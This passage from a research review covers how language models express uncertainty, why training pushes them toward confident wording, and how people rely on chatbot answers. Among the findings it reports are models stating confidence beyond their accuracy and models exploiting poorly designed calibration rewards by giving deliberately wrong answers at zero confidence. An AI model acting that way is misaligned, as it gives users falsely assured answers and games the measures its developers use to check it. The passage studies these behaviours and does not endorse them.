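
Token probabilities also apply to words rather than claims, so "9:40 in the evening", "21:40" and "twenty to ten" split the probability of one answer between them. Researchers get round this by asking the model the same question many times. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) defines the model's confidence in a claim as the share of its repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. If four replies in ten agree with 9:40 and six give other times, the model's confidence in 9:40 is 0.4. This measures how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. Ten replies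 of 9:40 would score 1.0 even though the time is wrong and the visitor would miss the boat.

### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True), a method Saurav Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, measures a model's confidence in a claim. The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability the model gives to the word "true". The different ways of writing 9:40 no longer matter, because the model is judging a single claim.

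The weakness of the method is that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in a multiple-choice question either in the model's own earlier reply or in a message from the user, then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. With P(True), the six models were on average 15.8 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The difference was 18.1 points when the models stated a percentage and 26.8 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same three measures.

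The researchers had planted these answers, including options the model would never have chosen, so an answer's position in the chat was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Some extra confidence would have been reasonable if the model had worked out the answers itself. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100 per cent. When the options appeared as the model's own, the average totals ran from about 198 to 315 per cent, depending on the method. When they appeared as the user's, the totals were still about 135 to 243 per cent. For the stated percentages, part of the gap may come from the prompt, which asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

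Calibration was also worse for the "own" answers. As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as though the user had supplied it, but ordinary users don't do this. When a visitor reads "9:40" and types "Are you sure?", the answer is still presented as the model's own, which is the condition that produced the inflated figures.

### A confidence figure on request

Anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is, without access to its internal probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence in the answers they favoured averaged 88 per cent, and 79 per cent of those answers were right.

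The nine-point average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, where they got 58.6 per cent right, and almost all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability is calculated from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2 per cent, while the real probability was 9.6 per cent. For the 20-year margin, the stated average was 80.5 per cent and the real probability was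 92.0 per cent. The stated probability therefore rose by only 46 points between these margins, while the real probability rose by 82.

People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues offer the same explanation for both. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so accuracy falls faster than confidence as a task gets harder. A chatbot's confidence figures are therefore most inflated on the questions where a warning would be most useful to the user.

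Stated figures are also coarse. Among ordinary chat models, 91.4 per cent of the LifeEval figures were multiples of five, compared with 61.1 per cent among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fewer than 1 per cent of token probabilities fell on such round numbers. The reasoning models also followed the real probabilities much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. The researchers dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged in words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of doubt a visitor is most likely to notice.

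*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 audit of newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had to choose an option, justify it in at most 30 words and give a probability from 1 to 100 that it was correct. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of ten models. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the widest gap among the eight was 59.6 points. Because confidence could not exceed 100, the model with that gap was right at most about 40 per cent of the time.

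These figures were still useful, because answers with higher stated confidence were generally right more often. They can help an auditor who has thousands of answers, even when they are of little use to someone who has only one. Choi and colleagues used them to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from a sample of 200 checked answers. The typical error was about 2.5 points when they sampled each confidence band in proportion to its size, but about 4.6 points when they drew equal numbers from every band, because most of the answers fell into a few bands.

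### From figures to words

Most people who ask a chatbot about a ferry do not want a probability, so the chatbot has to express its doubt in words, which are less precise than numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how people and models express doubt, reports that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent.

Models add errors of their own when they put probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts on topics such as floods, cancer and restaurants, and had them describe each one with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher probabilities.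 Giving the models the central probability, so that they had no statistics to work out, did not solve the problem.

The scoring in this experiment also marked models down for leaving some phrases unused, so a poor score does not always mean that the phrases were in the wrong order. The forecasts were also presented as another system's, not as the models' confidence in their own answers. Even so, the result suggests that a model with perfect access to its own confidence could still pick the wrong words for it.

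In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), Liu and Cohan tested whether models' hedges reliably reflect their confidence. They allowed for models using hedges differently from people. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9 would be using the word oddly, but a reader could learn what it meant. They told 13 models to answer questions from 11 datasets briefly and to use a hedge when uncertain. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, estimating confidence from repeated answers as Eikema and colleagues do.

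The models did not attach a stable level of confidence to each hedge. Within one dataset, a hedge's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Average confidence also differed little from one hedge to another. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread of these averages was only 8 per cent of their mean. If the mean were 0.8, a typical hedge's average would be within about 0.06 of it, although the model's confidence in individual answers varied much more. Larger models used their hedges more consistently than smaller ones, but the differences in confidence between their hedges were no clearer.

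Most models ranked their hedges in roughly the same order from one dataset to the next, but much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Without that marker, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model was unaffected. With most of these models, a reader could learn something from whether an answer had a hedge at all, but not much from whether the hedge was "probably" or "possibly".

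### The ordinary answer

All of these experiments asked for doubt in some form, and an ordinary question about a ferry does not. To measure what happens then, researchers compare model confidence, C, with expressed confidence, D, which is how sure the answer sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a single claim is

faithfulness = 1 − | D − C |

A plain assertion has a D of 1, so the ferry answer, with a C of 0.4, scores 0.4. To score a whole model, researchers group its answers into bands by the model's confidence, average the scores in each band, and then average the bands. If a model words every answer as a plain assertion, the score in each band equals the model's confidence there, and the overall average is about 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a reader can learn nothing about the model's confidence from its wording.

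*MetaFaith* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored near or below 0.5 when not instructed to express uncertainty. The models often used no hedges, and their average expressed confidence was close to 1.0 even when they were very uncertain. Asking them to express doubt where appropriate raised the scores by up to 0.2, and the wording of the request made no consistent difference.

In a March 2025 test, the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, the publisher and the date. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged in 7.5 per cent of its responses, and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response had been wrong, almost nine in ten of the wrong answers would have had no hedge.

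Ulmer and colleagues found more variety when they examined five commercial models directly. Some tended to use strengthening phrases when their answers were right and weakening phrases when they were wrong, while others did the reverse. How often a model hedged also depended heavily on the topic and the conversation.

There is good evidence that chatbots word their answers to short factual questions the same way whether or not they have grounds for them. The evidence is less complete for the newest systems, because the audit of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 measured stated confidence figures, not prose. Magnus's view that a chatbot's confidence is set independently of its claims is close to the truth for ordinary answers. It is too strong as a general rule, because the figures and hedges that models produce on request contain some information about whether they are right.

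### Why training favours sure wording

The comparison between base and conversational models suggests that the later stages of training contribute to the problem. It does not show which part of that training is responsible, because developers make several changes at once.

One possible cause is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like answers that sound sure, the chatbot will learn to sound sure.

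Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better of two different answers had the low confidence score and the worse had the high one, the models gave the worse answer the higher reward much more often than before.

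The researchers then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, and used it to train chatbots. These chatbots were better calibrated than ones trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. This is fairly strong evidence that a biased reward model causes overconfidence, at least in the confidence figures stated by models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

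The evidence about human raters is weaker. The data used to train reward models rarely contains confidence scores, so the models cannot simply have learned their preference for high scores from people's ratings of them. A preference for "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2" also doesn't prove a preference for "the ferry leaves at 9:40" over "I think it leaves at 9:40". Michael and colleagues mention raters' preference for confident answers only as a possibility.

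Right-or-wrong grading is the other main suspected cause. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a confidence of 0.4 in the answer 9:40 can expect 0.4 points if it answers and none if it admits ignorance. Guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero, even 0.01. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam in which students bluff because a blank gets no points. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its scale could still place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains something made up.

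The arithmetic is correct, and developers clearly want good scores on well-known benchmarks. It is harder to tell how much of the habit comes from this pressure, because a survey of benchmarks cannot show what training on them does. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains the lack of hedging. A grader who only checks for the right time gives "9:40" and "9:40, I think" the same point. This grading doesn't necessarily penalize the hedge, but it doesn't reward it either.

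Experiments with reinforcement learning come closer to a direct test, because the model learns from the right-or-wrong grade itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that using such a reward to train models to reason made their calibration worse. This supports the part of Kalai and colleagues' argument about training, although the study again measured confidence stated as a figure, not the wording of answers.

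### Training models to word their doubt

Eikema and colleagues train a model to match its wording to its confidence. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs no information about which answers are correct. They ask the model the same question ten times and work out its confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradict it. A fixed table turns that confidence into a phrase, such as "certain" above 0.9, "likely" between 0.55 and 0.7, and "somewhat doubtful" between 0.3 and 0.4. Another model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model then trains on the rewritten answers. After that, it can hedge suitably without answering ten times first.

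The table shows the results for OLMo2 13B, the largest model tested, on three sets of short factual questions. The model was trained only on questions like those in the first set, PopQA.

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness, prompt asking for hedges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness after training | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
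| Accuracy, ordinary prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy after training | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

The training closed about half the gap between uninformative wording and a perfect score, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points. A different table of phrases worked just as well. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge how sure each answer sounded, and its judgements closely matched their own on a sample of 100 answers.

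Some of the new answers read strangely. Asked who directed a film called *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." On PopQA, where the model knew little, it labelled over half of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". By the same table, the ferry answer would become "It is somewhat doubtful that the last ferry leaves at 9:40". This matches the model's confidence, but a person in the same position would more naturally say they weren't sure and suggest checking the timetable.

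A more basic limit is that the hedges reflect how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are true. A model that answers 9:40 every time would be trained to present it as certain, even if it is wrong. Eikema and colleagues accept this and regard correctness as a matter for earlier training. Their models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters and answered questions with a single short claim, so the method still needs to be tested on larger models and longer answers.

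Other researchers bring in the truth by rewarding a model for how well its stated confidence matches the outcome. Damani and colleagues have the model reason about a question, give an answer and state a confidence, q. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's real chance of being right is 0.4. If it claims certainty, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of −0.2. If it states 0.4, it earns 0.64 or −0.16, an average of 0.16, and no other figure does better. In general, an honest figure earns the square of the chance of being right. The model therefore does best to choose its most probable answer and be honest about it. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favours both accuracy and calibration, and in their experiments it improved calibration where the ordinary reward had made it worse.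 *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) states the reward in a more general form, in which the squared term can give way to other scoring rules that make honesty the best policy.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the penalty for a poor confidence figure counted double, an honest answer with a 0.4 chance of being right would score −0.08 on average. The model could score zero by giving a plainly wrong answer, such as that the last ferry leaves in 1850, and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards. They were less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mainly on the harder questions, where giving up would be expected to score higher than an honest attempt.

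Leng and colleagues devised a reward that can be calculated without knowing the right answer. The reward model scores an answer with its stated confidence removed, and the method compares that score with a running average of recent scores. High confidence raises the reward for an answer that is better than average and lowers it for a worse one. This method and their retrained reward model both reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model cut the calibration error of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. In October 2026, *RL-ARC* proposed using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives at the end.

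These rewards improve a numerical confidence estimate, which helps the visitor only if the chatbot displays it or words its answer to match. Eikema and colleagues describe earlier work by Neil Band and colleagues that tried to use reinforcement learning to make the hedges in longer texts reflect how often the claims are right.

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the tests instead. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a threshold t. The model would get one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty would be one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold, so the model with 0.4 confidence in 9:40 should decline at both thresholds. Some national exams, including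 earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

They want to build these thresholds into established benchmarks, because a separate test for invented answers would have little influence alongside many tests that reward guessing. Users would lose some correct answers along with the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a threshold of 0.5 would remove 24 wrong answers and 16 right ones. The proposal also leaves open where to set the threshold. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake is likely to do, but that this harm varies too much between uses and users for that to be practical. For example, a wrong answer about the time of the last ferry could do more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

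## How users judge answers they cannot check

A visitor who reads that the last ferry leaves at 9:40 has little to judge the answer by except its text. The wording of ordinary answers reveals little about the model's confidence, but a reader might still notice a weak explanation or an odd detail. Researchers can measure how well people use such clues by asking them how likely an answer is to be right, then comparing their ratings with whether it is right and with the model's confidence.

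Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with three models and 301 people in the United States. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.

### Rating answers by their text

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave short answers to trivia questions. Participants rated the probability that each answer was right. They saw no confidence figures, and those who judged the trivia answers were told not to look anything up.

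For the multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, it was P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. The table compares model confidence with the participants' ratings. The last column comes from the second experiment, described below.

| Answers from | Measure | Model confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, wording matched to model confidence |
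|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Model confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the users' ratings reached only 0.59 or 0.60, not far above chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and it was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models.

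The calibration gap varied more. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mostly because participants gave high ratings to answers that were often wrong. The gap was 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. That model's signals understated how often its trivia answers were right, so its own calibration error was nearly as large as the participants'.

People who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at judging answers about it. Among those who judged GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference too small to count as evidence of better judgment.

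The explanations may have helped so little partly because of how the researchers obtained them. For the multiple-choice questions, they told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, so it generated justifications for both right and wrong answers.

### Changing the wording and the length

The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, tested the effect of changing the text. The researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. Each version began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

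The researchers spread the nine versions evenly across the questions, regardless of the model's confidence, so participants saw "I am sure" on weak answers as well as strong ones. A press release from UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, nevertheless describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence.

The wording had a large effect. Participants rated "I am not sure" clearly lower than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am somewhat sure" lower than "I am sure". This held for all three models and both kinds of question.

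Some of the effect may have come from the reasons in the explanations rather than their wording. The researchers produced the unsure versions by asking the model to explain why it was not sure, so these explanations often contained grounds for doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but its short, unsure explanation suggested that the velocities might differ and endorsed another option. A reader who then doubted the answer was responding to an argument, though a bad one. The bare statements avoid this problem because they contain only an answer and a level of confidence.

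User-perceived confidence was also highest for long explanations, lower for short ones, and lowest for bare statements. The extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. Both figures are below the 0.59 to 0.60 of the first experiment, presumably because the wording was as likely to mislead participants as to help them. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of accuracy.

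This suggests that a paragraph about summer sailings and evening demand would have made the visitor more likely to believe the 9:40 ferry time, but no better at spotting the mistake.

### Matching the wording to model confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a chatbot chose its wording according to its confidence, p. They used a rule with two thresholds:

- "I am not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
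- "I am somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "I am sure" if p > θ₂

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. Under this rule, a model confidence of 0.4 would change the ferry answer to "I am not sure that the last ferry leaves at 9:40."

The researchers simulated the rule instead of testing it in a new experiment. They took the ratings from the second experiment and kept only those where the wording matched the model's confidence. If the model's confidence in an answer was 0.4, they kept the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure" and discarded the others.

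Among the ratings they kept, both gaps were smaller. The discrimination gap fell from 0.16 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, from 0.14 to 0.09 for PaLM2, and from 0.19 to 0.09 for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap fell to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for PaLM2. For GPT-4o mini, the users' ratings were slightly better calibrated than the model's own signals.

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. But averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's users was 0.65 and the ECE 0.20, still better than the 0.59 and 0.26 for default explanations. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the model rewrote its default explanation to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

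The simulation may also understate the potential effect of matched wording. The participants had seen hedges on strong and weak answers alike, so they had no chance to learn that a hedge meant anything. Users of a chatbot that consistently followed the rule could learn to take its hedges seriously.

### Why participants' own answers did not improve

People who saw the multiple-choice questions also had to answer them after reading the model's answer. They chose the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time and were about as accurate as it was. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51 per cent right, compared with the model's 52 per cent, and those who saw PaLM2's got 45 per cent right, compared with its 47 per cent.

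When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. They had therefore overruled it on questions where it was less accurate than usual, but their own answers were even less accurate.

Matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence made people better judges of those answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives option A a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question, and its answer is worded as uncertain. The reader learns that A is probably wrong, but not which of the other three options is right. Those three share the remaining 0.6, so switching to one at random gives a 0.2 chance of being right. A reader who takes the warning seriously but knows nothing about the subject should therefore still choose A.

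A warning is more useful to someone who has other ways to act on it. The visitor could walk down to the harbour and read the timetable, or have dinner early. The experiment offered no such choices, so its results don't show that a hedge would have been useless to the visitor.

### Selected questions and newer evidence

The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence over a wide range, so many of the questions were hard for the model. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent of its questions right, PaLM2 50 per cent, and GPT-4o mini 63 per cent. On a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions, GPT-4o mini got 85 per cent right. Someone who rated every trivia answer at 0.85 would be right on average for the broad sample but 22 points too high for the selected one. We can therefore learn little about everyday use from the size of the calibration gap. The AUC results are less sensitive to the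 choice of questions, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

The participants also mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. Someone who lived on the island would know that 9:40 was wrong. All three models are now old, so their explanations may differ from those people read today.

Model confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did in this study. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUCs usually between 0.70 and 0.85.

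Several studies from 2026 examine how users judge chatbot answers, although none repeats the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

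| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. Their figures only partly support this. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4, so people who read one told the two apart slightly better than people who saw only the answer. If each verdict is treated as a yes-or-no rating, the AUC rises from 0.53 to 0.58. With only 25 people in each group, the 4-point rise could easily be chance. The results are consistent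 with the earlier study's finding that people judge such answers poorly, since even the best groups had an AUC of only about 0.60.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the wrong answers contained serious errors. One told the owner of a snake plant to water it every day and put it in direct sunlight, and another calculated an acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing.

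Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, giving right answers an average of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would be rated above a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time (an AUC of 0.55), compared with 50% by chance. Most participants also saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence, which the researchers had set to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, so displayed confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

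The researchers prepared the answers themselves and collected the ratings in June 2025, so the experiment tests readers more than it tests any current model. People also have less reason to think hard about an answer in a screenshot than about one they need to catch a boat.

The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a chatbot's confidence meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." This is close to the assurance view, in which the hearer leaves it to the speaker to justify a claim. A single interview can't show how common that attitude is.

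*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did worse on questions it had answered wrongly. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before replying, and the answers they trusted more were not always the better ones.

### Answers with no marker of confidence

The ferry answer contained neither "I am sure" nor "I am not sure". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to such plain assertions. They asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about capital cities that few people know. Participants saw only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", and not the answer itself. They had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

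Participants relied on 89.4 per cent of emphatic replies, 86.3 per cent of plain ones and 9.5 per cent of hedged ones. They treated answers with no marker of confidence almost the same as answers stated with certainty. Responses to phrases in between varied more: 44 per cent relied on "I think it's", 52 per cent on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 64 per cent on "I believe it's".

These participants saw unhedged replies among dozens of hedged ones. If a source often hedges, it makes sense to take an unhedged reply as a sign of confidence. A chatbot that almost never hedges gives no such sign, so its users might learn to discount its unhedged replies. The experiment couldn't test this because Marvin hedged often.

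*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the same group, shows that people adjust to how confident a source usually sounds. They relied less on a moderately confident phrase from a system that usually sounded certain than on the same phrase from one that usually sounded unsure. Opening with a greeting unrelated to the answer, such as "I'm happy to help!", also raised reliance slightly, by about 1.7 points on average. The researchers left plain assertions out of these experiments because people so rarely reject them.

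In the Marvin study, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people learn from their mistakes. Three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. This time they saw Marvin's full reply and found out after each round how they had done.

In one group, Marvin sounded certain only when right and hedged only when wrong. These players soon relied almost entirely on the wording and made the correct choice in 97 per cent of rounds. In another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with great certainty during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on them 73 per cent of the time. Marvin's wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, but these players made the correct choice in only 86 per cent of them. A third group, for whom Marvin had at first hedged some right answers, reached 98 per cent in those rounds.

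People can therefore learn how much to trust a chatbot's wording if someone tells them each time whether the answer was right. The visitor gets that feedback only at the harbour, and people who ask a chatbot about history may never get it.

### The same test in other languages

Languages differ in how much their speakers hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines whether these differences affect how models express confidence and how people respond.

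The researchers first gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, with example answers showing the models how to mark their certainty. The models largely followed each language's norms for expressing certainty. In Japanese, 59 per cent of GPT-4o's markers were hedges, compared with about 4 per cent in English. It used more emphatic expressions in German and Mandarin.

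They then recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Each person answered 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, and again saw only the beginning of the AI's reply. Because the same people answered in both languages, the comparison doesn't depend on differences between users from different countries. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it.

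| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic replies that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Emphatic GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| The two multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The bottom row shows what Rathi and colleagues call the overreliance risk, the chance that an emphatic answer is wrong and the user relies on it anyway. It was about one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English. People also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so the many Japanese hedges protected users less than one might expect. Readers seem to take a hedge less seriously where hedging is normal.

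The risk figures are rough because they multiply reliance rates from geography questions by error rates from exam questions, which assumes that people would rely on exam answers just as readily. The calculation also leaves out how often a model uses emphatic wording in each language. GPT-4o used it less in Japanese, so the share of all Japanese answers that mislead someone in this way could be lower than the table suggests.

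People seem to rely on plain and emphatic answers about equally, at least in English. The Marvin experiment doesn't support the paper's further claim that people rely more on plain answers, since reliance there was about 3 points lower for plain answers. The bilingual participants relied somewhat less on plain answers in French and German than in English.

### The confidence heuristic

People also trust others more when they sound sure, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In 2004, Price and Stone asked participants to compare two imaginary financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than the record justified. Participants tended to prefer this adviser and to think the extreme figures showed greater knowledge.

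Thomas and McFadyen used game theory in 1995 to give a reason for the habit. Suppose two people want the same outcome and each has some private information. If both speak with a confidence that matches their evidence, they can follow whoever sounds surer and will usually act on the better evidence without having to explain all of it. The method fails when a speaker's confidence doesn't match the evidence, as with the adviser whose probabilities were too extreme.

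In the chatbot experiments, people seem to apply the same habit to chatbots. The experiments don't prove this, because none of them compared how people judge the same sentences from a chatbot and from a person. People may also have beliefs specific to computers, such as that a machine wouldn't give an exact time unless it had looked it up.

A dislike of unsure answers may affect how chatbots are trained. Zhou and colleagues examined some of the human preference data that developers use to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking emphasis. The difference in hedging is small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

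A reward model trained on this kind of data showed a much stronger preference. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with replies that stopped after an opening such as "I think it's", so only the wording could affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

People trust a source less once they know it was wrong. In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants learned whether the answer in the screenshot was correct only because the researchers told them. They then rated their trust in the chatbot again. Trust in chatbots that had been wrong fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale, and it fell more after confident mistakes than after hesitant ones.

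## What hedges and warnings do to reliance

A hedge could have helped the ferry visitor only by changing what they did, for example by prompting them to walk to the harbour and read the timetable. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had no such way to check answers. Other researchers have tested hedges and warnings on people who could check an answer or had to decide whether to act on it.

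### A hedge at the start of an answer

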